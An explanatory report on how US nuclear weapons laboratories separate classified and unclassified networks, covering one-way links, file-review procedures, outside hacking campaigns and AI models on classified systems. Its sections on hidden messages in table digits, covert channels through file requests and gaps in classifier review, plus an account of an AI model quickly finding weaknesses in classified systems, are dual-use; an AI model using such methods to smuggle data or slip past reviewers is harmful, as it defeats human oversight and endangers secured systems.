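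Staff can also reach one of the classified networks, the National Security Network, from outside its secure buildings. According to Stern, a Sandia team introduced this remote access in January 2025, using commercial technology approved by the National Security Agency. Encrypted classified traffic travels over unclassified networks, and a single delivery system can carry both classified and unclassified traffic.

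The systems share a physical connection, so encryption has to separate them, and this is not an air gap as CISA's glossary defines it. The laboratories had already accepted relying on encryption for the lines between sites. Remote access extends that reliance to individual users and their devices, which can be lost, stolen, or used where someone else can see the screen.

### Where the laboratories put their supercomputers

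A laboratory often buys closely related supercomputers and puts them in different tiers. Livermore's El Capitan, one of the fastest in the world, does classified work. Tuolumne has the same architecture but sits in the Collaboration Zone, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives its speed as more than 288 petaflops. RZAdams, in the Restricted Zone, has one-ninth as many nodes (the individual computers that make up a supercomputer) as Tuolumne. It appears to use the same design, because the figures in the laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* give both machines the same peak speed per node.

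Los Alamos has a similar arrangement. *LANL Platform Planning and Update* (Grider, 2023) pairs the classified Tycho with the unclassified Rocinante. Tycho had about 2,700 nodes and Rocinante had 508. Of Rocinante's nodes, 380 had the same kind of memory as Tycho's, and the other 128 had the faster memory used in Crossroads, a larger classified machine. Programmers could therefore prepare code for both classified machines on Rocinante. Grider labelled Rocinante "open", but it is now in the Restricted Enclave.

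These pairs reduce the need to take anything out of the classified tier. A programmer can find and fix most faults on the unclassified machine, where outside experts can help, then move the finished program to the classified one. If the programmer had written it on the classified machine, someone would have to review it before an outside expert could see it.

Several classified supercomputers began with unclassified work. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (Johnston, 2013) reported that Livermore had moved its 20-petaflop Sequoia to classified work, exclusively for the weapons simulation programme. Los Alamos opened Venado in April 2024, used it for a year of unclassified science, then moved it to a classified network. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computation there, said that the move had always been planned but had happened quickly because of the pace of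 AI (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science*). Venado now runs AI models for researchers from all the NNSA laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

El Capitan's move is the best documented. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) records that the manufacturer's staff installed the machine in spring 2024 and that its first users worked on it in the Collaboration Zone. Before the machine could join the classified environment, the manufacturer had to finish its tests and Livermore had to run at least three unclassified programs from the weapons simulation effort. One of them used 4,096 nodes at once. Livermore formally accepted the machine in October 2024 and moved it to the classified side in March 2025.

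Starting a new supercomputer in the open makes practical sense. New machines have many faults, and the people best able to fix them often work for the hardware and software suppliers. On a classified machine, they would need clearances or escorts, and the laboratory would have to check error logs before sending them out.

Moving back is harder, and the laboratories' announcements do not mention plans to do so. A Sandia machine called Red Storm, installed in the mid-2000s, suggests why. Staff could switch it between classified and unclassified work without moving disks, because its processor cabinets had no hard drives, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world's most efficient in two of six categories*. The classified and unclassified sides each had their own connections to the outside, as Rarick's diagrams show, and the processors between them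 could be assigned to either side. Sandia could also divide the machine and run both kinds of work at the same time.

Sandia had to design Red Storm from the beginning to switch between classified and unclassified work. Many later machines keep more data near their processors. Trinity, a classified Los Alamos supercomputer, had nearly 4 petabytes of flash storage, which retains data when the power is off. To return such a machine to unclassified work, a laboratory would have to remove the storage or be certain it had erased all classified data, including from any smaller components that keep settings or logs.

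It would also gain little by doing so. The weapons programme pays for most of these machines and needs their capacity, while unclassified users often have a sister machine. A supercomputer is usually out of date by the time the programme has finished with it. Roadrunner, for example, had fallen from first in the world to seventh by April 2011.

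## How a file moves between the unclassified and classified tiers

Staff who develop a program on one of Livermore's unclassified supercomputers must move it to a classified machine to use it for weapon work, and sometimes need to bring results back. Livermore handles both transfers with its File Interchange Service, the best documented transfer system at the three laboratories. Files usually reach the classified side within 15 minutes, over a one-way link. Files returning to the unclassified side are carried on tape, after two derivative classifiers have reviewed them.

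### Sending a file in

Anyone with accounts on both an unclassified and a classified machine can apply for permission to send files to the classified one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory requires approval from the computer coordinator in the applicant's organisation, and the permission does not expire.

Suppose a physicist has received measurements of copper under pressure from a university and needs them for a classified simulation. The files are in the Collaboration Zone, and the physicist starts the transfer at 9:00 a.m.

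1. The physicist packs the files into one TAR archive, because the service cannot process folders and changes spaces and hyphens in file names to underscores.
2. The physicist logs on to the zone's transfer server with a PIN and a token code, and copies the archive into a directory called TO.
3. By 9:05 the server has queued the archive. It sends files in batches, oldest batch first.
4. Between 9:10 and 9:15 the archive appears in a directory called FROM on the classified transfer server.
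5. The service does not announce arrivals, so the physicist logs on from a classified machine, looks for the archive, copies it and unpacks it.

Livermore does not require anyone else to look at the contents. It sets no limit on the size of a single file, but the system's capacity is 1 terabyte. A transfer that large would take longer than usual unless the link is very fast, since moving 1 terabyte in 15 minutes requires about 9 gigabits a second. The laboratory still offers tape for very large one-time transfers, which holds 3 terabytes and generally takes up to four hours.

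The transfer servers refuse connections from outside the laboratory, even over a VPN, but staff working remotely can log on to a machine on site and connect from there.

### How a one-way link works

An ordinary optical connection has two fibres, one for each direction, each with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. A one-way link leaves out one of the fibres. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999) describes a link that an Australian defence laboratory built from standard parts. Its single fibre carried light from the less classified computer to the more classified one. An inspector could see that the return fibre was missing, but would also need to check that nobody had replaced the receiving sensor with a part that could transmit.

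The transmitting unit would not work unless it detected incoming light, which normally comes from the unit at the other end. Stevens solved this with a third unit that did nothing except shine light into the transmitter's sensor.

Most network software also needs a return path. With TCP, the protocol behind much internet traffic, the sender waits for a reply from the receiver before sending data, then resends anything the receiver does not acknowledge. Over a one-way link the first reply never arrives, so the transfer never starts. Stevens instead used UDP, a simpler protocol that sends data without waiting for a reply.

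This is why such a system needs a server on each side. Ordinary file-transfer programs need replies, but users can still use them to log on to the server on their own side, because only the link between the servers is one-way.

The sender cannot find out whether a file has arrived, so the design has to allow for errors in advance. *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer* (Nilsen, 1997), a Sandia patent, describes one solution. The sender transmits everything at least twice. The receiver tests each copy with a checksum, a number calculated from the data that almost always changes if the data change. If both copies are damaged, the receiver sounds a warning tone so that an operator can arrange another transfer.

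If random errors damage one copy in a thousand, they will damage both copies only about once in a million transfers (0.001 × 0.001). But sending everything twice halves the link's useful speed and does not help if the receiving computer is switched off. Nilsen therefore suggested that the sender also transmit regular lists of the files it had sent, so the receiver could detect any that were missing.

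Stevens numbered each transmission, and software on the classified side listed the numbers that needed resending. A person had to take that list to the unclassified side, because an electronic connection for it could also have leaked secrets. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made the link its standard inward route, it told users to call its help line if a file had not arrived within 15 minutes.

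Nilsen built the Sandia device for arms control work, to make unclassified monitoring data available to people on both classified and unclassified systems. He explained in Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* that data could not go back "unless your photodetector turns itself into a light bulb". Owl Computing Technologies licensed the technology. Livermore calls its own link "OWL", short for "One Way Link", so the name is not evidence that Livermore uses the company's product.

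Software alone can also make a connection one-way. *The Saga of the One-Way Wire*, by Lovato and Miller, describes how a US Navy oceanographic centre replaced tapes with a network connection between its unclassified and classified supercomputers in the 1990s. The connection could carry signals both ways, so the centre relied on security labels in the operating system, and on a shared directory that the receiving machine could only read, to stop classified data from leaving. The centre got faster ocean forecasts, but secrecy depended on correct settings and on engineers' changes to the operating system.

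### Bringing a file out

Most Livermore users cannot send anything out of the classified tier. They have a TO directory on the classified server, but the service does not transfer what they put in it. To get permission, users must specify the kinds of files they want to move and have a division leader or department head approve the request. They must renew their accounts every year.

The laboratory also assigns each of these users to a pool of derivative classifiers who know the subject. According to the request form, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), pool membership lasts one year unless the approving manager enters another date.

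Suppose the copper simulation has finished and the physicist, who has this permission, wants to bring out a table of melting temperatures. Livermore sets no standard time for the review, so this example allows two hours.

1. At 1:00 p.m. the physicist saves the table as plain text and copies it into the TO directory on the classified tape server.
2. The physicist contacts a classifier from the pool, who moves the file into a review area where the physicist can no longer see or change it.
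3. The classifier copies the file to another classified machine and reads it in a text editor.
4. A second classifier reads it too, either from a separate copy or on the first classifier's screen.
5. At 3:00 p.m. the first classifier marks the file "pass". If either had found classified information, the first would have marked it "fail", and the software would have deleted it and overwritten the disk space.
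6. Operators write the file to tape and carry the tape to the unclassified server. The table is available between 4:00 and 5:00 p.m.

The review area keeps the original file out of the user's reach while the classifier reads a copy, so the user cannot get a harmless table approved and then replace it with something else.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guidance is not entirely clear about when the second review is mandatory. Its quick guide for classifiers requires one for every file, but its general rules for the pools still leave it up to departments. The quick guide probably describes current practice better, and it matches Richardson's two-person rule of 1999.

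Classifiers at Los Alamos were almost always senior scientists or engineers with a Q clearance, according to *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018). They had to pass a test before starting and another every two years, and could not review documents outside their assigned subjects. They could confirm that a table contained no classified information, but could not declassify anything, even if it seemed harmless.

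Passing this review does not allow the physicist to publish the table. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reminds users that data need a separate review before leaving the laboratory.

### When tape served both directions

In 2006 operators carried tapes in both directions between the unclassified and classified networks, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*. Most files going to the classified network arrived within an hour, but none could be larger than 2 gigabytes. Two people had to carry out and witness each of these transfers. Usually only one operator was on duty at weekends, so the service stopped. A user who could not wait could telephone the operators, walk over to their building and act as the second person.

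The rule requiring a witness for tapes going in may exist because an operator who takes a tape into a classified machine room could also bring one out with secrets on it. The one-way link removed the need for most of these trips.

Outward transfers had been suspended for much of the laboratory. Each directorate (a large division of the laboratory) could resume them only after refilling its pool of classifiers and revising its transfer policy to meet current security requirements. The manual's revision history suggests that this began soon after the Lee case. By June 2000 Livermore had cut its categories of outward permission from four to two, one for users who could submit files for review and one for everybody else. It had also abolished "permits" that loosened the review of some files.

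Livermore's notice about suspended transfers was still in place in August 2006. Some directorates may have gone seven years without a routine way to bring files out, or the notice may have been out of date. The laboratory kept tightening the rules in the meantime, adding in November 2000 that some files might need two classifiers and introducing annual renewal in October 2005.

The one-way link arrived some time after that manual. It was already running as a faster alternative to tape when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made it the standard route for inward transfers on "Tuesday, February 11". The announcement does not include the year, but after 2006, February 11 fell on a Tuesday in 2014, 2020 and 2025. 2014 seems most likely, because the limit was then only 10 gigabytes a file and Restricted Zone users logged on with a type of token that the laboratory has since replaced.

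Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also added a one-way link to iSNSI, a separate classified network. Files still leave that network only on tape.

### Harmful files going in

The one-way link keeps secrets from leaving the classified network but does not stop malicious software from entering it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells users they are responsible for guarding against viruses, worms and Trojan horses. Stevens recommended adding virus checkers and filters that block unexpected traffic. Livermore's public instructions do not describe either, although the laboratory may use them without disclosing it.

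An intruder might get a harmful file through the link without attacking the link itself. If the intruder took over a cleared programmer's account in the Collaboration Zone and altered a simulation program there, the programmer might send the altered version in and run it on a classified machine. The intruder might also be able to send a file directly, because the transfer server accepts stored keys from the zone's supercomputers in place of a token code. That file would arrive in the programmer's directory, but someone would still have to open or run it.

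Once running, the hostile program could not send anything back over the link, but it could delete files or change simulation results, and people might not notice a small change. It could also spread beyond Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which lists tools for copying files directly to classified storage at Los Alamos and Sandia.

### Secrets hidden in files coming out

The hostile program might also be able to send a message by the outward route. Suppose it prints 10,000 results to eight digits, of which only the first six have physical meaning. The program can replace the last two digits of each result with part of a coded message. Two digits have 100 possible values, so each pair can carry about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), and the 10,000 results can carry about 66,000 bits. That is roughly 8,300 characters, or four pages of text.

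Those digits would look like ordinary rounding noise to a classifier. Finding the message would probably require running a clean copy of the program and comparing the results. An accomplice could read the message from the table on the unclassified network, or in a journal if the physicist published enough digits. The one-way link would not prevent this, because the message leaves by the outward route.

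In 2001, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory documented MOLE, a program for classifiers to use when they read text files. One simple way to hide text is to end a line with a character that sends the cursor back to the start without moving it down, so that the next line covers the first on the screen. The laboratory designed MOLE to display these hidden lines and ring a bell at each one. MOLE also flagged characters outside the standard English set, and treated a file as binary if they made up more than 1 percent of it. It would not have detected a message hidden in the last digits of the numbers in a table, because those digits are ordinary characters. The laboratory's current public instructions tell classifiers to use a text editor and do not mention MOLE.

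Images and films go through a separate process with specialised classifiers, and they can hide much more data. A picture with a million pixels normally has three colour values per pixel, so changing the lowest bit of every value could hide 3 million bits, about 45 times as much as the table, with almost no visible change. Livermore does not publish how it reviews images, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removes hidden data.

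### What the reviewers can miss

Livermore accepts TAR archives going into the classified tier but tells classifiers to reject any binary file coming out, including archives. This rule would have stopped Lee from putting one false label on a whole archive, because he would have had to submit each file separately in a form a classifier could read.

Common software can turn any binary file into a long string of letters and digits, which is technically text but looks like gibberish. A classifier should reject it, but the rule then depends on that person's judgment.

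Some weaknesses come from the procedure itself. When the review software asks which files to approve, a classifier who presses Return approves every file the software is holding for that user, including files the classifier has not opened. The published commands also do not include a separate approval by the second classifier. The first classifier enters "pass" for both, so the second review seems to depend on staff following the procedure.

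Users also choose which classifier in their pool to contact, and may choose a close colleague, who is more likely to understand the data but may also be more trusting. Two honest classifiers in the same pool could approve different files on different days without noticing that together they reveal a secret. Sinkula told classifiers at Los Alamos to consider such combinations, but they can do so only if they know what else has been released.

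A file can also be unclassified and still not be allowed in the zone where it arrives. Livermore bars UCNI (sensitive information about nuclear facilities and materials) from the Collaboration Zone. At Los Alamos, a derivative classifier needed separate authorisation to make decisions about UCNI and could not review files for export controls. If Livermore divides the work in the same way, a classifier there could correctly rule that a file is unclassified even though it breaks the zone's rules, and the user would have to notice the violation.

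All this reading takes time, and a later section considers whether it would work for the output of AI models.

### Sandia, Los Alamos and the federal rules

Sandia publishes little about how its "Authorized Transfer Points" handle files leaving the classified network. More is known about how it has brought files in. *Building an FTP guard* (1998) is about engineers whose classified designs include unclassified parts. If they keep copies of the parts' files on both networks, the copies eventually stop matching. Sandia built a "guard", a computer between the two networks that let the engineers fetch the current files without carrying tapes.

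The paper also discusses letting people on the classified side choose which unclassified files to fetch. This is convenient, but each request sends information to the unclassified side. If 1,024 files are available, each request can carry 10 bits, so a hostile program could spell out a secret by requesting files in a particular order. Livermore avoids this problem by requiring users to send files from the unclassified side. Sandia's later *File Transfer Protocol Guard Version 1.5* did not move files from the classified network to the unclassified one.

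By 2022 Sandia had a team for what the government calls cross-domain transfer. In *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), the team's leader listed one-way links and carrying files by hand as two transfer methods, and told colleagues that the national laboratories' problems differ from those of the usual customers for cross-domain systems.

Los Alamos has published less about its current transfers. The Mercury system that Lowe described dates from 1996, and Sinkula's handbook mainly covers how to classify documents. The handbook does show that the type of review depended on the audience. In 2018, a page on the internal Yellow network needed approval from one derivative classifier, while a document on a classified subject generally had to go to the laboratory's Classification Office before public release.

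Federal rules allow these differences. In its current cybersecurity order, the Department of Energy (2024) lets the heads of its main offices adapt protections to their own risks and missions. For classified systems, the department also applies the requirements of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets standards across the government. NNSA's own directive takes the same risk-management approach and draws on the same standards.

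The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the security requirements for cross-domain products used across the government. It tests the products and publishes a list of those that meet its "Raise the Bar" guidelines.

The Defense Department has automated some of its own transfers. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, June 2025) announced that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) could now use an Amazon Web Services product to move data between its unclassified and classified software development systems. Staff had often burned files onto CDs and carried them across.

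DISA did not explain how the system inspects files or whether it moves them in both directions. If it only brings software in, Livermore's link was already doing that. Automating outward transfers would be much harder for a weapons laboratory. Software can check a file's format, search for marked text and remove hidden characters, but deciding whether a table of numbers reveals something about a weapon takes someone who knows the subject and the classification guidance.

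## Attacks from outside, 2003 to 2026

Unlike Lee and Quintana, who already had access to the classified files they took out of Los Alamos, people attacking over the internet start with no access. Since 2003, at least four outside hacking campaigns have reached computers at Sandia, Los Alamos or NNSA. None has been publicly reported to have reached a classified network, but most public accounts rely on unnamed officials or on short statements agencies issued while still investigating.

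### Titan Rain, 2003 to 2005

In September 2003 Shawn Carpenter, a network security analyst at Sandia, helped investigate a break-in at Lockheed Martin, the defence company whose subsidiary then ran the laboratory. Several months later, a very similar attack hit Sandia. According to Time's *The Invasion of the Chinese Cyberspies*, Carpenter compared notes with someone in Army cyberintelligence and came to suspect a much larger campaign. Federal investigators code-named it Titan Rain.

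The intruders took over a hidden section of a hard drive, compressed as many files as they could and sent them to computers in South Korea, Hong Kong or Taiwan, and from there to mainland China. Before leaving, they erased their traces and installed a small program that would let them back in. Each attack took 10 to 30 minutes. A weekly report like the one NADIR had produced at Los Alamos could have helped investigators, but would have come too late to stop the theft.

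The group kept improving its tools. On November 1, 2004, it used a new scanner program to target military data, according to Thornburgh's *Inside the Chinese Hack Attack*.

Carpenter pursued the group from home at night by breaking into the computers it was using. He traced it to three routers in the Chinese province of Guangdong. He planted code in one of them that e-mailed him whenever the group made a connection, and within two weeks he had almost 23,000 messages. On one server he found detailed drawings for a NASA spacecraft bound for Mars. He also copied a large collection of files stolen from Redstone Arsenal, an Army base.

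Time reported that the files stolen across the whole campaign up to then were not classified, though many were under strict export controls. It did not report which Sandia network the intruders entered, how they got in or what they took there. It called the penetrated networks "secure", a word that often means classified at the laboratories, but the stolen files suggest that Time was using it more loosely.

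Carpenter and other analysts believed the Chinese government was behind the campaign. China called the charge "totally groundless". US officials told the magazine that they did not yet know whether the hackers worked for a state, a company or themselves.

Sandia fired Carpenter and took away his Q clearance, saying he had misused confidential information from his job. US law forbids Americans to break into foreign computers, so the laboratory had good reason to object to the pursuit. But Carpenter says his superiors also forbade him to tell anyone what he had learned, although the same group had repeatedly attacked the Army. In Computerwoche's interview *Reverse hacker describes ordeal*, he recalled being told that the matter was "not my concern". If his account is right, Sandia held back information that other victims could have used.

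### The Yellow network, November 2007

Los Alamos told its employees on November 9, 2007, that hackers had broken into its unclassified network. Nextgov's *National labs suffer cybersecurity breaches* (2007) identified this as the Yellow network, the protected tier. The attack came barely a week after one on Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where intruders reached a database with the names, birthdates and Social Security numbers of people who visited the lab between 1990 and 2004.

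A Los Alamos spokesman, quoted in ABC News' *Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs*, said that "a significant amount of data was removed" and that forensic investigators were still working out what it was. Another spokesman, quoted in SpaceWar's *US labs under cyberattack*, said the number of compromised computers was in "single figures". GAO counted more than 25,000 devices on the network at about that time, so the attackers had compromised less than 0.04 percent of them. The loss could still be large, because one computer with access to shared directories can hold or reach a great many files.

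Los Alamos did not disclose how the attackers got in. At Oak Ridge, attackers made more than 1,000 attempts with carefully targeted messages. Livermore received about 1,000 e-mails with attachments in October and November, and said its defences had stopped them and no data had been lost. Oak Ridge's director thought the attack on his laboratory was part of a coordinated attempt on many institutions, but Los Alamos would not say whether its break-in was connected.

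The attackers could plausibly have got in through an e-mail attachment, since GAO found in 2008 that the laboratory filtered attachments weakly. The firewall would have done little to stop a program that an employee opened on a computer behind it.

The laboratory's statements do not show whether the attackers took any of the network's UCNI, NNPI or export-controlled data, or whether staff noticed and cut off the theft while it was happening.

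### SolarWinds, December 2020

The next known attackers got in through a supplier, SolarWinds, whose Orion software many large organisations used to manage their networks. The attackers hid malicious code in Orion, which customers trusted and installed. A firewall offers little protection when the organisation itself installs the malicious code.

*U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2020) reported that NNSA and the rest of the Department of Energy were among the victims. Its source said the attack had affected unclassified systems. The German broadcaster DW relayed a Politico report in which officials said the hackers had also got into Sandia and Los Alamos. The officials said the worst damage in the department was at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate gas and power transmission. Russia denied involvement.

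E&E News' *Major hack hits energy companies, U.S. agencies* quoted a former leader of Los Alamos's cybersecurity response team, who pointed out that Sandia was publicly listed as a user of SolarWinds products. This makes the report about Sandia more believable, but having the software does not prove that the attackers used it.

The Department of Energy's statement of December 18, *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), said that "at this point" investigators had found the malware "isolated to business networks only", and that it had not affected the department's essential national security work, including NNSA's. The department had disconnected all the software it identified as vulnerable.

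"Business networks" probably excludes the classified networks, but it could cover both the open tier and much of the protected one, because it is not the name of a tier. The department also did not say what the attackers had taken.

An air gap would have given only partial protection against this method. Classified networks also need management software, which has to be brought in from outside. If a laboratory had installed an infected copy of Orion in its classified tier, the malicious code would have crossed the gap with official approval. It could have damaged systems there, but the attackers could not have sent it orders or received files over the internet. No public account describes an infected copy reaching a laboratory's classified tier.

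### SharePoint, July 2025

In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The flaws affected organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers. The US cybersecurity agency warned, in a notice quoted by ProPublica, that the flaws let an intruder read everything stored there and run programs over the network.

Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been using the flaws since as early as July 7 (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). The attacks began to affect the Department of Energy on July 18, the day before Microsoft released its fixes, so even an administrator who installed every fix immediately would have been exposed when the attacks started.

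NNSA was one of hundreds of victims of the Microsoft SharePoint hack. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cited a person with knowledge of the matter who said the attackers were not known to have compromised sensitive or classified information. Ben Dietderich, a department spokesperson, said the same on the record. These statements describe what investigators knew in the first days, so they don't establish that nothing was taken.

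The department said the attack had hit only "a very small number of systems". It credited its cybersecurity systems and its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, which left fewer SharePoint servers of its own open to attack. It did not attribute the limited damage to the separation between tiers.

The trade publication CSO Online later reported that foreign hackers had used the SharePoint flaws to break into the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons. CSO's source, whose account appears in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, said National Security Agency staff were at the plant by early August. Slashdot's summary dates the break-in to August, but the passages it quotes mention August only for the arrival of the federal team, so July seems more likely.

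The breach affected the plant's ordinary IT systems but not its production machinery, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant*, which summarizes the same report. Outside specialists thought the machinery was probably on an isolated network, but the plant had not confirmed this.

The sources also disagreed about who the attackers were. CSO's source suspected Russians, while Microsoft had linked the wider wave of attacks to Chinese groups. The security firm Resecurity suggested that Chinese groups developed the attack and Russian criminals reused it once it was public, which would reconcile the two accounts.

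Kansas City matters to the laboratories because it makes the kinds of parts that Sandia designs, and because NNSA's Enterprise Secure Network connects the weapons plants to the laboratories. The public reports do not say that the attackers reached that network.

### How much the pattern supports separation

| Target | Way in | Deepest tier reported | Reported losses | What stopped or limited the attack | Who says so |
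|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia, Titan Rain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown at Sandia; unclassified files elsewhere | Unknown | Time |
| Los Alamos, 2007 | Undisclosed, possibly e-mail | Protected | "A significant amount of data" | Undisclosed | Laboratory spokesmen, in Nextgov and ABC News |
| NNSA, Sandia and Los Alamos, SolarWinds | Malicious code in trusted software | Unclassified "business networks" | Undisclosed | Department disconnected the software | Department of Energy; unnamed officials, in DW |
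| NNSA, SharePoint | Flaws that had no fix when the attacks began | Unstated | Nothing sensitive or classified known | Few vulnerable servers | Department spokesperson, in ProPublica and Slashdot |
| Kansas City, SharePoint | The same flaws | Ordinary IT systems | Unknown | Unknown | CSO Online's source, in Slashdot and ExecutiveBiz |

The table is consistent with the idea that outsiders get into only the unclassified tiers. But the 2007 attack is the only one for which a laboratory itself said which network the attackers had entered. The tier is missing for Sandia in the Titan Rain campaign.

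Four campaigns are also too few to show much about the security of the classified networks. Suppose that one campaign in five reached a classified network and that every campaign became public. The chance that all four known campaigns reached only unclassified networks would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Now suppose that campaigns that reached a classified network were only a quarter as likely to become public as the others. They would then make up about 6 percent of publicly known campaigns, and the chance of seeing none in four would rise to about 78 percent. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a public record with no classified intrusions would be unsurprising even if the classified networks had a serious problem.

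Intrusions into classified networks are probably less likely to become public. A careful intruder might have gone unnoticed at Los Alamos in 2009, given the gaps GAO found in the classified network's logs. If staff did notice an intrusion, the government could classify the incident.

The way these attacks worked is better evidence for separation than the number of reported cases. The Titan Rain group sent files out through a chain of computers on the internet, and the SharePoint attackers needed a server they could reach. If a network has no connection to less sensitive ones, outside attackers can't reach its servers or send files out over the internet. The known losses of classified information at the laboratories came through people with legitimate access. In the same summer as the SharePoint attacks, the operator of the Kansas City plant settled a case over classified information that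 had reached unauthorised staff, as the Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025) records.

Even perfect separation of the networks would protect only what is in the classified tier. Much of the laboratories' valuable information is outside it, including Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information (NNPI) and export-controlled software. A foreign intelligence service could also use stolen personal records, such as those from Oak Ridge, to choose people to approach.

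Reports from other parts of the government in 2026 are similar. In August the Justice Department said it had disrupted a long-running campaign by China-backed hackers against at least seven federal agencies or institutions, according to *DOJ shuts down China-sponsored hacking tools that targeted federal agencies* (Scripps News, 2026). In November hackers got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Classified systems were unaffected, according to a source cited in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Days later, *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (Associated Press, 2026) described another breach that had not affected classified systems. These cases have the same weakness as evidence, since an agency is much freer to discuss a break-in when nothing classified was involved.

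The laboratories' classified networks have also gained remote access and NNSA's Amazon cloud since most of the attacks in the table. Neither addition means that an outsider can get in, but the networks now depend more on encryption and correct settings, so a good record from when they were isolated is weaker evidence that they are secure today.

### The military infection of 2008

Malware can reach an isolated network if somebody carries it there. In 2008 an infected memory stick was plugged into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. In a 2010 article in *Foreign Affairs*, William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, wrote that the malware copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected through both unclassified and classified systems. He attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency.

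Programs of this kind spread through the ordinary use of memory sticks. A soldier uses a stick on an infected computer, and the program copies itself to the stick. When the soldier plugs the stick into a classified machine to move a document, the program runs there and infects other sticks. It can also hide copies of secret files on a stick and send them out when someone plugs the stick into a computer with an internet connection. This is slow and depends on luck, but it doesn't require a dishonest insider.

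Lynn wrote that the program could pass data to servers under foreign control, but he did not say that it had taken any. The Pentagon banned memory sticks that November but did not officially describe the infection of its classified systems until almost two years later.

This route would have been harder at Los Alamos by then, because disabling ports after the Quintana case also blocked infected sticks from being used in them. The protection is incomplete, because staff who are allowed to carry files by hand still need some working drives.

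### Mythos and the classified systems, June 2026

In June 2026, two accounts emerged of a test in which Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, looked for weaknesses in classified US government systems. The accounts differ on what the model did.

Senator Mark Warner spoke first, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, as his source.

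On June 23 an anonymous US official gave a more limited account in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The National Security Agency and Anthropic declined to comment.

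A model can identify a flaw by detecting an outdated program with a known weakness. Breaking in means using the flaw to gain access, which another control may prevent. Warner was repeating what he said someone else had told him, and the official was unnamed, so neither account is strong enough to settle whether Mythos broke in. Both support the narrower claim that Mythos found weaknesses in classified systems quickly.

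Neither account names the systems or says that the tests included any network at the weapons laboratories. They also do not say where the testers connected the model. If they connected it inside a classified network, the result is little evidence of whether an outsider could cross an air gap, but it is a warning about what an intruder or a dishonest employee could do once inside.

That possibility is the more worrying one for the laboratories. The inspector general's 2013 audit found critical weaknesses on classified-type systems at Los Alamos that staff could have fixed years earlier. An air gap made such delays less dangerous because few people could reach the flaws and fewer had the skill to use them. A model that finds flaws in hours removes much of the need for skill, so someone with an ordinary account and a way to run such a model on the network could be as dangerous as an expert.

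## 2024 to 2026: model weights on a classified supercomputer, and isolation inside AI companies

The laboratories' classified networks now hold AI model weights as well as weapon designs. In the one publicly documented case, OpenAI supplied Los Alamos with the weights of its o3 model in 2025. AI companies keep their own copies of such models in commercial data centres. Since 2024, outside researchers have proposed isolating those copies much more strictly, and companies have adopted some of the measures.

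### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's newest "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers at Livermore and Sandia. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, Microsoft would also take part.

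OpenAI normally keeps the weights of its most capable models to itself. Customers send questions over the internet to servers that run the model, which send back answers. That can't work on a network with no internet connection, so OpenAI had to put the model on the network itself.

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the o3 weights. Joshua Keating reported this in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. OpenAI had released o3 to customers a month before the delivery, so the model's capabilities were already public and the guards were protecting the weights themselves.

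OpenAI has not published the size of o3. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take 1 terabyte. That is about 1,240 times as much data as Wen Ho Lee collected in 1993 and 1994, but it would fit on a portable drive. Carrying the drive by hand avoids exposing the weights to any network on the way.

This was a low-to-high transfer, so it could not leak weapon secrets. But Los Alamos had to trust OpenAI about what it was installing. It could not review the weights the way an engineer reviews a program's source code before running it, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading a trillion numbers.

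The sources disagree about when Venado changed networks. On May 1, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory described the move as under way. On August 28, the laboratory wrote that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Keating dated the move to August and wrote that the system was first used for a wide range of scientific research.

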